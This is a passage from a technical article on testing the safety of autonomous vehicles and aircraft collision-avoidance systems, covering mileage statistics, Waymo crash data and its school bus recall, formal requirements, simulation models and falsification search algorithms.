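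The 8.8 billion miles follow from the Monte Carlo formula. A standard error of 20 per cent requires 1/(p × 0.2²), or 2.3 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock ask for a 95 per cent confidence interval, which multiplies the distance by 1.96². The distance in the bottom row would give a fleet that is 20 per cent better than human drivers an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it.

These distances have hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of 272 million miles. But the rate reached 1.38 in 2021, so a fleet that took a decade to finish its test might have to meet a different standard by the end. The distances are also slightly optimistic, because one crash can kill several people, so deaths are not quite independent.

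### Bystanders and new software

Even a developer with unlimited time would have reasons to avoid testing this way. Corso and colleagues warn that real-world tests can be too dangerous during development. On the RAND figures, a developer would have to wait for about 96 deaths to estimate a human-like death rate to within 20 per cent. Human drivers would kill about as many people over the same distance, but that would not justify experimenting on pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Trained operators behind the wheel reduce the danger but complicate the evidence, because after each intervention engineers have to work out whether the car would have crashed without it.

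Software updates cause another problem because the calculation assumes that p stays the same throughout the test, and an update can raise or lower it. Strictly, the count should restart with every release, but this is usually too severe, since a change such as a new map display does not affect the brakes. A Bayesian analysis can instead use the old results as a starting belief about the new version, but someone must justify how much of the old evidence still applies. This is hard for a large neural network, because retraining it on one kind of scene may change its behaviour in another.

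The driverless taxi company Waymo pools all the driverless miles it has ever driven in most of its published safety research. Waymo explains that dividing them by software release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway because the fleet has grown. Pooling makes sense for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it provides much less evidence about last month's software. A release used for eleven weeks on a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would accumulate 44 million miles, about a sixth of the distance needed for a claim about deaths.

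Simulation removes the danger to bystanders, and engineers can repeat the same runs after every update. But the number of runs needed is still a problem, and the results now depend on how closely the simulation resembles the real world.

### What Waymo's miles can settle

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their RAND report, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At more than 4 million miles a week, the rate Waymo gave in an earlier update, a fleet would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and about 42 years to drive 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock considered such distances out of reach for test fleets, but Waymo's commercial fleet has now exceeded every distance in the injury and crash columns of their table.

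Waymo's data hub reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and neither the Waymo nor the human data includes much driving in snow.

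For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 per cent, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small count, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the upper end of a 95 per cent interval around that count is 8.8 crashes, still 85 per cent below 58. Misclassification is a more serious worry. Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this category and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one in time. A few missing reports could therefore double the count, though the difference would still be large.

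These are a company's figures about its own product, but the methods come from peer-reviewed papers and the underlying data are public. The most recent paper covers 56.7 million miles and breaks the results down by crash type. Waymo says the paper shows 92 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides independent support. It reports the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, which counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate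 is based on 64 crashes, so by the formula above its relative error is 1/√64, or 12.5 per cent, which is far smaller than the difference between the two rates.

Deciding which crashes to count introduces more uncertainty than chance does. The researchers' data included 736 public-road crashes from all companies, and they classed only 22 per cent of these as reportable. A standard that admitted twice as many Waymo crashes would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.6, still well below the human rate. The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate for their cars.

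It is still unclear whether Waymo's vehicles have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's total is almost equal to the 272 million miles in the 3/p rule, but the rule applies only to a record with no deaths, and the data hub does not report fatal crashes separately. The company states that it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in the areas where it operates. It may not need billions of miles to do so, because the 11 billion in the RAND table applies to a fleet that is only 20 per cent better than human drivers. A fleet with a tenth of the human death rate could expect 0.3 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have a 74 per cent chance (e⁻⁰·³) of driving that distance without one.

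Waymo has also tried to shorten the wait by reconstructing fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the mistakes people make, but the test cannot reveal other kinds of mistakes because it uses only human crashes.

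Kalra and Paddock were therefore too pessimistic about what fleets would eventually be able to measure, but they were right that developers could not drive far enough to demonstrate safety before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo's miles come from a service that was already carrying passengers, so somebody had to approve that service on other grounds.

### Six million aircraft encounters

The evidence for random simulation is better in aviation. In one comparison using 5,956,128 simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ with ACAS X and 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ with its predecessor, TCAS, a reduction of 20 per cent. If every encounter carried equal weight, those probabilities correspond to about 1,039 and 1,298 near mid-air collisions, each with a relative error of about 3 per cent, and the difference between the systems is more than five times its standard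 error. Confirming a 20 per cent reduction in deaths on the road would take 11 billion miles of driving.

Plain simulation worked here because each run began with two aircraft close enough to be a potential threat to each other. Most flying time contains no such encounter, so simulating all of it would have wasted nearly all the runs. Analysts can estimate separately how often encounters occur, then multiply that rate by the probability of failure per encounter to get a failure rate per flight hour. Estimating a failure probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ with a 10 per cent error takes only about 570,000 runs. The engineers could also build their encounter model from radar recordings, and they had good equations for the motion of the aircraft.

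Random simulation was a good way to decide which system was safer overall, but a lower total does not guarantee that the new system is better in every kind of encounter. It could prevent many near mid-air collisions and still cause a few that TCAS would have avoided. Lee and colleagues point out that such cases are even harder to find by random sampling than ordinary failures, because one system has to fail in an encounter that the other handles safely. Random simulation was therefore a poor way to find the new system's remaining weaknesses.

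### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then sent NHTSA a list of 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates.

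On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm, so in at least some of these cases the cars had recognised that they had to stop. All the recalled vehicles had received new software by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the affected software began with the 20 August release and ended before the 5 November release. Waymo evaluates each release before deploying it, so its evaluation evidently missed or underestimated the defect.

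Education Week (2026) reports that violations in Austin continued after the recall, and that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, which was three months before the first recalled release. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a violation from 12 January 2026 together with the earlier ones in Austin. It has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the later violations have the same cause as those that led to the recall.

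When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer also said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Cars can have a good average crash rate and still have a specific, repeatable fault in a situation where the potential victims are children. A car that passes a stopped bus without touching anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, and even an occasional collision might barely change an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Cameras on the buses exposed the pattern because they recorded violations whether or not anyone was hurt.

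Random testing is also an inefficient way to find such a fault. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and sets off too early one time in 50. Random driving would produce one violation every 500,000 miles on average, and nearly all of those miles would involve no stopped school bus. A tester who put a stopped bus in every simulated run would need about 50 runs. This works only if the simulator includes school buses and a person or search algorithm selects one for the test.

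## Modelling the requirement, the people and the surroundings

A simulation with many school buses will not flag a car for passing a stopped one unless testers have defined that as a failure. If the only requirement is that the car must not hit anyone, a run in which it passes a stopped bus can end with a positive safety margin. Testers make such choices before the search begins, and a better search algorithm cannot make up for a bad choice.

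### The requirement as a formula

Engineers usually write the requirement in a formal language, because English is ambiguous and a computer has to score every run. A widely used language for cyber-physical systems, according to Corso and colleagues, is *signal temporal logic* (STL). Its building blocks are inequalities about quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. Engineers join them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), then add "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) or "until" (U). If h is the horizontal and z the vertical distance between two aircraft in feet, the separation rule becomes

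□ ¬(h < 500 ∧ z < 100)

Two aircraft must never be too close horizontally and vertically at the same moment, so one may cross directly above the other if there is enough height between them. The formula "stopped U arm retracted" requires a car to stay stopped until the school bus has retracted its stop arm. Some "eventually" requirement is also needed, because otherwise a car that never left its parking space would pass every test. A finite run can violate such a requirement if it has a time limit. For example, ◇ ("eventually") with the interval [0, 100] and the condition "distance to goal < 10" fails if the vehicle has not come within 10 feet of its goal after 100 seconds.

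The safety margin follows from the formula by fixed rules. Each inequality contributes the amount by which it holds, so h ≥ 500 contributes h − 500. "And" takes the smallest contribution, "or" takes the largest and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" the largest. Since "not both too close" means the same as "far enough apart horizontally or vertically", the margin of a run is

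margin = min over time of max(h − 500, z − 100)

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 800 feet per second while one climbs away from the other at 30 feet per second:

| Time (s) | h | z | h − 500 | z − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 60 | 1,200 | −40 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 900 | 90 | 400 | −10 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | −400 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 700 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
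| 4 | 1,500 | 180 | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 |

The smallest number in the last column is 20, but the aircraft satisfied the rule by only about 5 feet. The table has one row per second, so it misses the moment just after 1.5 seconds when the horizontal distance drops below 500 feet and the vertical distance is 105 feet. If the aircraft had been 10 feet closer vertically throughout, the table would still show a margin of 10 feet, even though a near mid-air collision had occurred between two rows. Testers can detect this mistake by repeating the runs with the smallest margins at a shorter time step.

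The scale of each variable can also change which run appears closer to failure. At the worst moment of run A, the aircraft are 560 feet apart horizontally and 50 vertically, so the margin is 60. At the worst moment of run B, they are 300 and 140 feet apart, so the margin is 40, and a search would treat B as closer to failure. If testers first divide each distance by its limit, the margins become 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B, which makes A the closer one. The problem gets worse when a requirement combines metres with degrees or metres per second. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the margin, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges, which testers may not know in advance. One method they describe keeps a separate margin for each variable and learns during the search which one to reduce next.

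Rescaling never changes the sign of the margin, so poor scaling cannot turn a safe run into a failure. The usual sign of poor scaling is a search that concentrates on one variable and finds only one type of failure, or none.

A wrong requirement changes which runs count as failures. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes tests of software that flies search-and-rescue drones. The researchers wrote a decision tree that defined the correct response to each command and ran 11,160 simulated flights. Of these, 77 failed, and the researchers reduced them to 11 distinct failures. When they reviewed the 11 with the software's lead architect, they found that three were correct behaviour, because the decision tree did not account for several commands putting the autopilot into the same mode. Engineers tend to find overly strict requirements this way because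 they examine failures, but a requirement that is too lenient counts a faulty run as a success, and probably nobody looks at it.

### The disturbances and their probabilities

Testers also decide what may vary. Their tests cannot reveal failures caused by changes in anything they hold fixed. If they fix the weather, for example, finding no failures is evidence only for that weather. To search for likely failures or estimate how often failures occur, testers need probabilities for everything that varies. These can come from data, expert judgement or a deliberate upper bound.

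Aviation has unusually good data. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) presents a model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built for aircraft with transponders, which answer radar signals. It covers encounters in which an air traffic controller may already have intervened, so the two aircraft's movements can depend on each other. A separate model covers encounters in which intervention is unlikely. The simulated encounters typically last a minute or less and begin after the other layers of protection, including air traffic control, have failed to keep the aircraft apart.

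*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains how researchers build such models. They find encounters in raw radar tracks and use them to train two *Bayesian networks*, which specify how the probabilities of each variable's values depend on other variables. One network generates the initial situation, including altitudes and speeds. The other, a dynamic network, generates each later time step based on the one before.

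The dynamic network matters because pilots who are climbing tend to keep climbing. Suppose vertical speed has a standard deviation of 10 feet per second. If a simulator drew a new, independent value every second, the ups and downs would mostly cancel, and after half a minute an aircraft would typically be 10 × √30, or about 55, feet from its original altitude. If it kept its initial vertical speed, it would typically be 300 feet away. In the first simulator, an ordinary steady climb would be extremely improbable, so a search for likely failures would rank it far too low. The method of Lee and colleagues assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent given the simulation's state, so the state has to include whatever makes behaviour persist.

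*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* warns that there may be too few radar recordings to model new types of aircraft accurately. Testers then have to rely on experts or deliberately choose a distribution that is worse than they expect. In the pedestrian example, one crossing in 90,000 ends in a collision if both errors have a standard deviation of 1. A cautious tester who assumes 1.5 gets one in 430. If that rate is acceptable, the tester has strong evidence that the system is safe enough, because the real rate should be lower. But the tester learns little from an unacceptable rate, since the cautious assumption may explain why it is so high.

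Underestimating the standard deviation is more dangerous. With a value of 0.8, the estimate drops to one in 18 million, almost 200 times too low. Wrongly assuming that errors are independent can also make the estimate far too low. If poor light makes the software misjudge both distance and speed, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the collision probability rises to one in 3,800. Choosing a wider distribution to be cautious can also lower the estimate if only a narrow range of small errors can trigger the fault, because those errors become rarer as the distribution widens.

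The estimate doesn't reveal any of these mistakes. With enough runs, its statistical error will be small even if the disturbance model is wrong, because that error measures only the variation from random sampling. To find out how much the estimate depends on the model, testers have to repeat the calculation with other plausible distributions. They can also check whether everyday events, such as hard braking, are as frequent in the simulation as in recorded traffic.

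### Pedestrians, drivers and pilots

A recording of real traffic is the most realistic model of people until the system under test does something that the original driver did not. Suppose two recorded cars cross a junction at 15 metres per second, one 20 metres behind the other, and testers replace the first car with their own. If their car brakes for a pedestrian, the recorded car behind cannot react and drives into it. Replaying recordings in this way produces a cluster of rear-end collisions that an attentive driver would have avoided. The opposite error, missing a collision that could happen, is harder to notice. A recorded pedestrian who waited at the kerb because the original car was approaching fast will wait again, even if the new car slows down to let her cross.

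Driver models therefore calculate each movement from the current situation. In the Intelligent Driver Model, a common choice for simulated traffic, a driver's acceleration is

a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the preferred speed, s the gap to the car in front and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The driver's preferred gap, s*, depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T, and comfortable rates of acceleration a and braking b. Suppose a driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind the car in front, with v₀ = 20 metres per second, s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, and a = 1 and b = 1.5 metres per second squared. If the car in front is travelling at the same speed, the driver slows gently, at 0.8 metres per second squared. If it is travelling 5 metres per second slower, the driver brakes at 6.9 metres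 per second squared.

In its basic form, this driver responds instantly and is never distracted, so traffic simulated with such drivers is too well behaved. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) reports that negligent drivers often run into the back of automated cars in American crash records. If a simulation contains almost no such crashes, its drivers are probably too attentive, and testers should add delayed reactions and lapses of attention.

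Many pedestrian models combine an attraction towards the destination with a repulsion from obstacles and other people. The pedestrian's intention needs its own probability, because someone standing at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a bus.

The safety of a collision avoidance system depends partly on whether and how quickly pilots follow its advice. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss criticize earlier simulations for giving pilots the same response behaviour in every encounter. Such simulations can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond, so they used radar recordings to build a model in which the response depends on the situation.

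A simulation can underestimate collisions if it ignores how pilots' compliance with collision-avoidance advice varies between encounters. In a hypothetical example, pilots follow the advice 95 per cent of the time in 900 ordinary encounters, and 1 per cent of those who ignore it collide. In 100 difficult encounters, they follow it half the time, and 10 per cent of those who ignore it collide. If following the advice always prevents a collision, the expected number of collisions is 0.45 + 5, or about 5.5. A simulation that used the average compliance of 90.5 per cent in every encounter would predict only 1.8, and one with perfectly compliant pilots would predict none.

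Simulated people can also be too hostile. If an algorithm controls the other vehicles and receives a reward for each collision, it may learn to ram the car under test. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones. In real crashes, drivers braked increasingly hard as the impact approached. In crashes generated by two existing methods, Strive and LD-Scene, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. The paper's generator, CrashSim, reproduced the braking. Testers can make the same check by plotting the other vehicle's acceleration over the last few seconds before each collision. They can also penalize movements that break traffic law, or make ramming very unlikely in the disturbance model.

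### Collisions that a careful driver would have avoided

Even realistic people sometimes cause collisions that no driver could prevent. A list of failures that mixes these with real defects is of limited use to engineers, so testers need a rule for separating them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules from Mobileye, bases the distinction on safe distances. A car at speed v behind another at speed u must keep a gap of at least

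vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b − u²/2B

where τ is its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, b the braking it then has to apply, and B the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. This is the earlier monitor's inequality with one change: the last term subtracts the distance the car in front covers while it brakes. For two cars at 15 metres per second, with τ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, the minimum is 15 metres. If the car under test was following at 10 metres when the car in front braked, the crash counts against it. If another driver had just cut in and left it only 10 metres, that driver is responsible, provided the car under test then responded as the rules require.

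Another test is based on the careful and competent driver referred to in R157, a UN regulation on automated driving. Researchers can run a model of this driver through the same encounter, and if the model avoids the collision, the system should have avoided it too. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a scenario generator, CARS, to produce only collisions that such a driver could avoid. In urban scenes, 88.7 per cent of its collisions were avoidable according to the main driver model, about twice the share for the best competing generator.

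CARS was designed around this criterion, so the comparison with other reference models is more informative. A Japanese driver model could have avoided 79.7 per cent of the same collisions, and RSS 97.1 per cent. All three models could have avoided 73.8 per cent, and none could have avoided 2.2 per cent. For the remaining 24 per cent, whether the system was at fault depends on which model the tester chooses. At roundabouts, the main model could avoid only 57.5 per cent of collisions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to the reference driver responding by braking, which resolves fewer conflicts on curved paths.

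The starting point of the comparison also matters. Suppose a car travels at 50 kilometres per hour past a row of parked vans, and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. A reference driver who needs 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops after 26.5 metres, so the collision appears unavoidable. But a careful driver might have slowed to 30 before reaching the vans, and would then have stopped within about 12 metres. Testers who start the comparison when the pedestrian appears will overlook excessive speed. They can recognise this mistake if many of the "unavoidable" collisions happen near blocked views. They should keep the excluded runs in any case, because an unavoidable collision still injures people and belongs in an estimate of total harm.

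### Scenarios from crash records

Crash records can suggest situations that testers would not have imagined, such as an unusual manoeuvre next to roadworks. Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 crashes reported to NHTSA and removed those without a published description, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. They sorted these into 20 clusters by their features and used a language model to turn a description from each cluster into a scenario.

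This procedure is good at generating ideas, but it does not reconstruct the crashes. The language model changes details that the simulator cannot represent and replaces crashes that are irrelevant to the system under test. A further step adjusts the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together. Of the 235 selected crashes, 214 happened at intersections, 20 on highways and one at a traffic circle. These shares reflect where the vehicles drove and what the researchers filtered out, so using them as probabilities would distort the disturbance model. Crash records also omit situations that automated vehicles have not yet encountered.

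### Whether simulated failures happen in reality

A system can pass in simulation but fail in reality, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call *false confidence*, or fail in simulation but pass in reality, which they call a *false alarm*. Their review, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported a safety outcome such as the collision rate. Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulated test will give the same result as a real one. The researchers note that better image quality may not change how a car behaves, while a small timing error can change the result if the car is close to the point where it has to brake.

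Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured verdicts directly. They drove a small robotic car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a matching simulation. They tested a neural network that steered by camera and a conventional planner that detected obstacles by lidar, which measures distance with light. In two intermediate set-ups, the real car moved while receiving either fully simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs:

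| System and track | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar planner, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
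| Lidar planner, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar planner, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29, but they never failed with the same system on the same track. Similar failure rates are therefore poor evidence that a simulator reproduces real failures.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also traced the lidar planner's failures to sensing. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The simulated sensors had been better than the real ones. The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate, with left turns 45 per cent too tight in open-loop tests, but this did not change the result. The experiment used a toy-sized car and few tracks, so its percentages may not apply to road vehicles. The finding about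 sensors is consistent with *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies in which practitioners said that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception.

The drone study gives a more favourable result. Its researchers flew a real drone to check six of the failures found in simulation, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched so violently between two flight modes that the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The two failures that did not recur both involved geofences, the virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross, which suggests that the simulator modelled geofencing badly. The four confirmed failures were valuable because the development team had found only one of the simulated failures in 18 months of its own testing.

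*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a test in which researchers recreated two generated scenarios with a full-size vehicle on a closed road and ran each 15 times. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 11 runs, and failed to avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 9. These results confirm that the scenarios were difficult for a real vehicle, but with 15 runs, a 95 per cent interval for the first failure rate is about 45 to 92 per cent. The researchers also could not detect false confidence, because they repeated only dangerous scenarios. To measure it, testers have to rerun simulated successes too, preferably including some with small margins.

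Comparing simulators with one another takes fewer resources but provides weaker evidence. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to predict when a simple simulator and a detailed one would give the same verdict, and used the detailed simulator only when the classifier predicted disagreement. On average, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as testing in the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer runs of the detailed simulator. It confirmed these failures in the detailed simulator but not on a real vehicle, and two simulators can share a mistake.

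*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated failures to help choose which expensive tests to run. The method compares results from the simulator and the system that is expensive to test in similar scenarios, and measures how closely they are related. The stronger the relation, the more the simulated results influence the choice of the next test, and they have no influence if there is no relation. In four tasks, including driving and the control of a four-legged robot, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other selection methods with the same number of expensive tests.

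## Searching for any failure

Once testers have written the requirement as a formula and decided what may vary, they can treat falsification as a minimisation problem. Every sequence of disturbances x produces a run f(x), and every run has a safety margin. The search looks for

the x that minimises margin(f(x)), within the limits set for each disturbance

and can stop at the first x whose margin is negative.

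Suppose testers limit both errors in the pedestrian example to between −6 and 6. The margin, 6 − x₁ − x₂, reaches its minimum of −6 at (6, 6), so a search that keeps minimising the margin ends there. This is a failure, because the car hits the pedestrian, but under the disturbance model both errors are that large in about one crossing in 10¹⁸.

Ignoring probability also makes the search fast. Collisions fill one eighth of the permitted square, so a tester who picks points from it uniformly at random needs eight tries on average, compared with 90,000 draws from the disturbance model. The choice of limits can matter more than the choice of algorithm. With limits of ±3.5, collisions fill 1 per cent of the square, and with limits of ±3 there are none.

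### Searching over whole sequences

A black-box optimiser has to learn from the runs it has already tried. *Simulated annealing* does this with a random walk that favours low margins. It might start at (1, 0.5), where the margin is 4.5, then pick a nearby point at random and run the simulator there. If the new margin is negative, the search is over. If it is lower than before, the walk moves to the new point. If it is higher, the walk still moves there with probability

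exp(−β · increase in margin)

and otherwise stays where it is and tries another neighbour. The number β usually grows during the search. At β = 1, the walk accepts a step that raises the margin by 0.8 with a probability of 45 per cent, and at β = 5 with a probability of 2 per cent. It can therefore leave a dead end early on and settles down later.

A random step may cross one of the limits. Corso and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to pick a direction, calculate how far the walk can go that way without leaving the permitted range, and then draw a step length within that distance. From (5, 0), for example, both errors can increase together by at most 1 or decrease together by at most 6.

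If each simulation takes minutes or hours, *Bayesian optimisation* is often a better choice. It fits a statistical model to the margins observed so far and uses it to predict the margin at untried points, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The next run is at a point where the predicted margin is low or the prediction is very uncertain. The usual model, a Gaussian process, scales poorly with the number of dimensions and the number of runs.

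Both methods ask very little of the simulator. It only has to accept a complete sequence of disturbances and return one number.

Long sequences are hard to search because each added step multiplies the number of possibilities. With five possible movements at each step, 20 steps give 95 trillion sequences and 40 steps give 9 × 10²⁷. Testers usually respond by letting the disturbances change less often. In one standard test problem, a driver controls the throttle and brake of a car for 100 seconds. If both could change every hundredth of a second, the search would have to choose 20,000 numbers. Limiting changes to every five seconds reduces that to 40, but the search then cannot find a failure that requires two quick taps on the brake.

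### Building the sequence piece by piece

An optimiser that finds a promising first ten seconds may lose them again when it changes the sequence. A *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT) stores them. Each node of the tree is a state that the simulation has reached, and each branch is the disturbance that led there. Take a car with adaptive cruise control following another car. The state consists of the gap and the speed at which it is closing, and the disturbance is how hard the car in front brakes. The tree already contains two states: a gap of 30 metres that is not closing, and a gap of 25 metres closing at 2 metres per second. It grows as follows:

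1. Pick a target state at random, such as a gap of 10 metres closing at 6 metres per second.
2. Find the state in the tree nearest to the target. Here it is the 25-metre gap.
3. From that state, simulate one second with several disturbances. If the cruise control has not yet reacted, braking at 0, 2 or 4 metres per second squared leads to gaps of 23, 22 or 21 metres, closing at 2, 4 or 6 metres per second.
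4. Add the result closest to the target, in this case the 21-metre gap. Stop if it is a collision, and otherwise return to step 1.

Because the targets are spread over all conceivable states, the tree tends to grow into unexplored areas. Stanford AI Lab reports that RRT found failures of an adaptive cruise control system that involved complicated movements of the car in front, which ordinary sampling would rarely produce. A variant by Markus Koschi and colleagues works backwards from a collision and was better at finding rare failures of such a system.

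RRT requires much more from the simulator, because testers must be able to read the state of the simulated world and return to an earlier one. If they cannot load a saved state, they can replay the disturbances from the start, but only if the simulator gives the same result every time. With replay, building a single branch of 100 steps takes 5,050 simulated steps instead of 100. The backward variant requires even more, since it must start the simulator from states that no run has yet reached.

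The tree does not remove the exponential growth. Corso and colleagues warn that long runs may require prohibitively large trees, and that RRT can perform poorly when the system can reach only a small part of the state space, because most targets then pull the tree towards unreachable states. The result also depends on the definition of "nearest". The example above adds metres to metres per second, so changing the scale of either could change which branch is selected.

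### What the 2026 competition found

The ARCH falsification competition compares current tools on the same simulated systems, including an automatic gearbox, a line of five cars, a pacemaker and a steam condenser. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of eight tools and of random testing, which picks inputs evenly from the permitted range. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial.

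The table covers four requirements with a fixed input format. It gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in those trials in brackets. ATheNA uses simulated annealing with hints from engineers, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, ForeSee focuses on one part of the requirement at a time, and GLLMPro uses OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs.

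| Requirement | Random | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| Gap between the last two cars regularly reaches 15 | 10 (12) | 10 (84) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (1) |
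| If the first two cars keep a gap of 9, the last two soon do too | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |

Random testing did surprisingly well, finding a failure in every trial on nine of the ten gearbox requirements. This was usually because a considerable share of the permitted inputs cause failures, as in the pedestrian example. On the third requirement in the table, random testing needed only 12 simulations on average to find a failure, while ForeSee never found one. Anyone who buys or builds a search tool should therefore compare it with random testing first.

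GLLMPro found a violation of the speed requirement with its first simulation in all ten trials. The inputs were called "throttle" and "brake", so a language model could infer that a car goes fastest with full throttle and no braking. The benchmark is also public, and GPT-5's training data may have included it. GLLMPro did much worse on the second and fourth requirements, where the right inputs are harder to infer.

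CRLFal looks strongest in this table, even though its entrants limited it to 100 simulations per trial. However, they did not submit results for every system, and Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. The means also leave out failed trials, so a tool that solves only the easy trials can appear fast.

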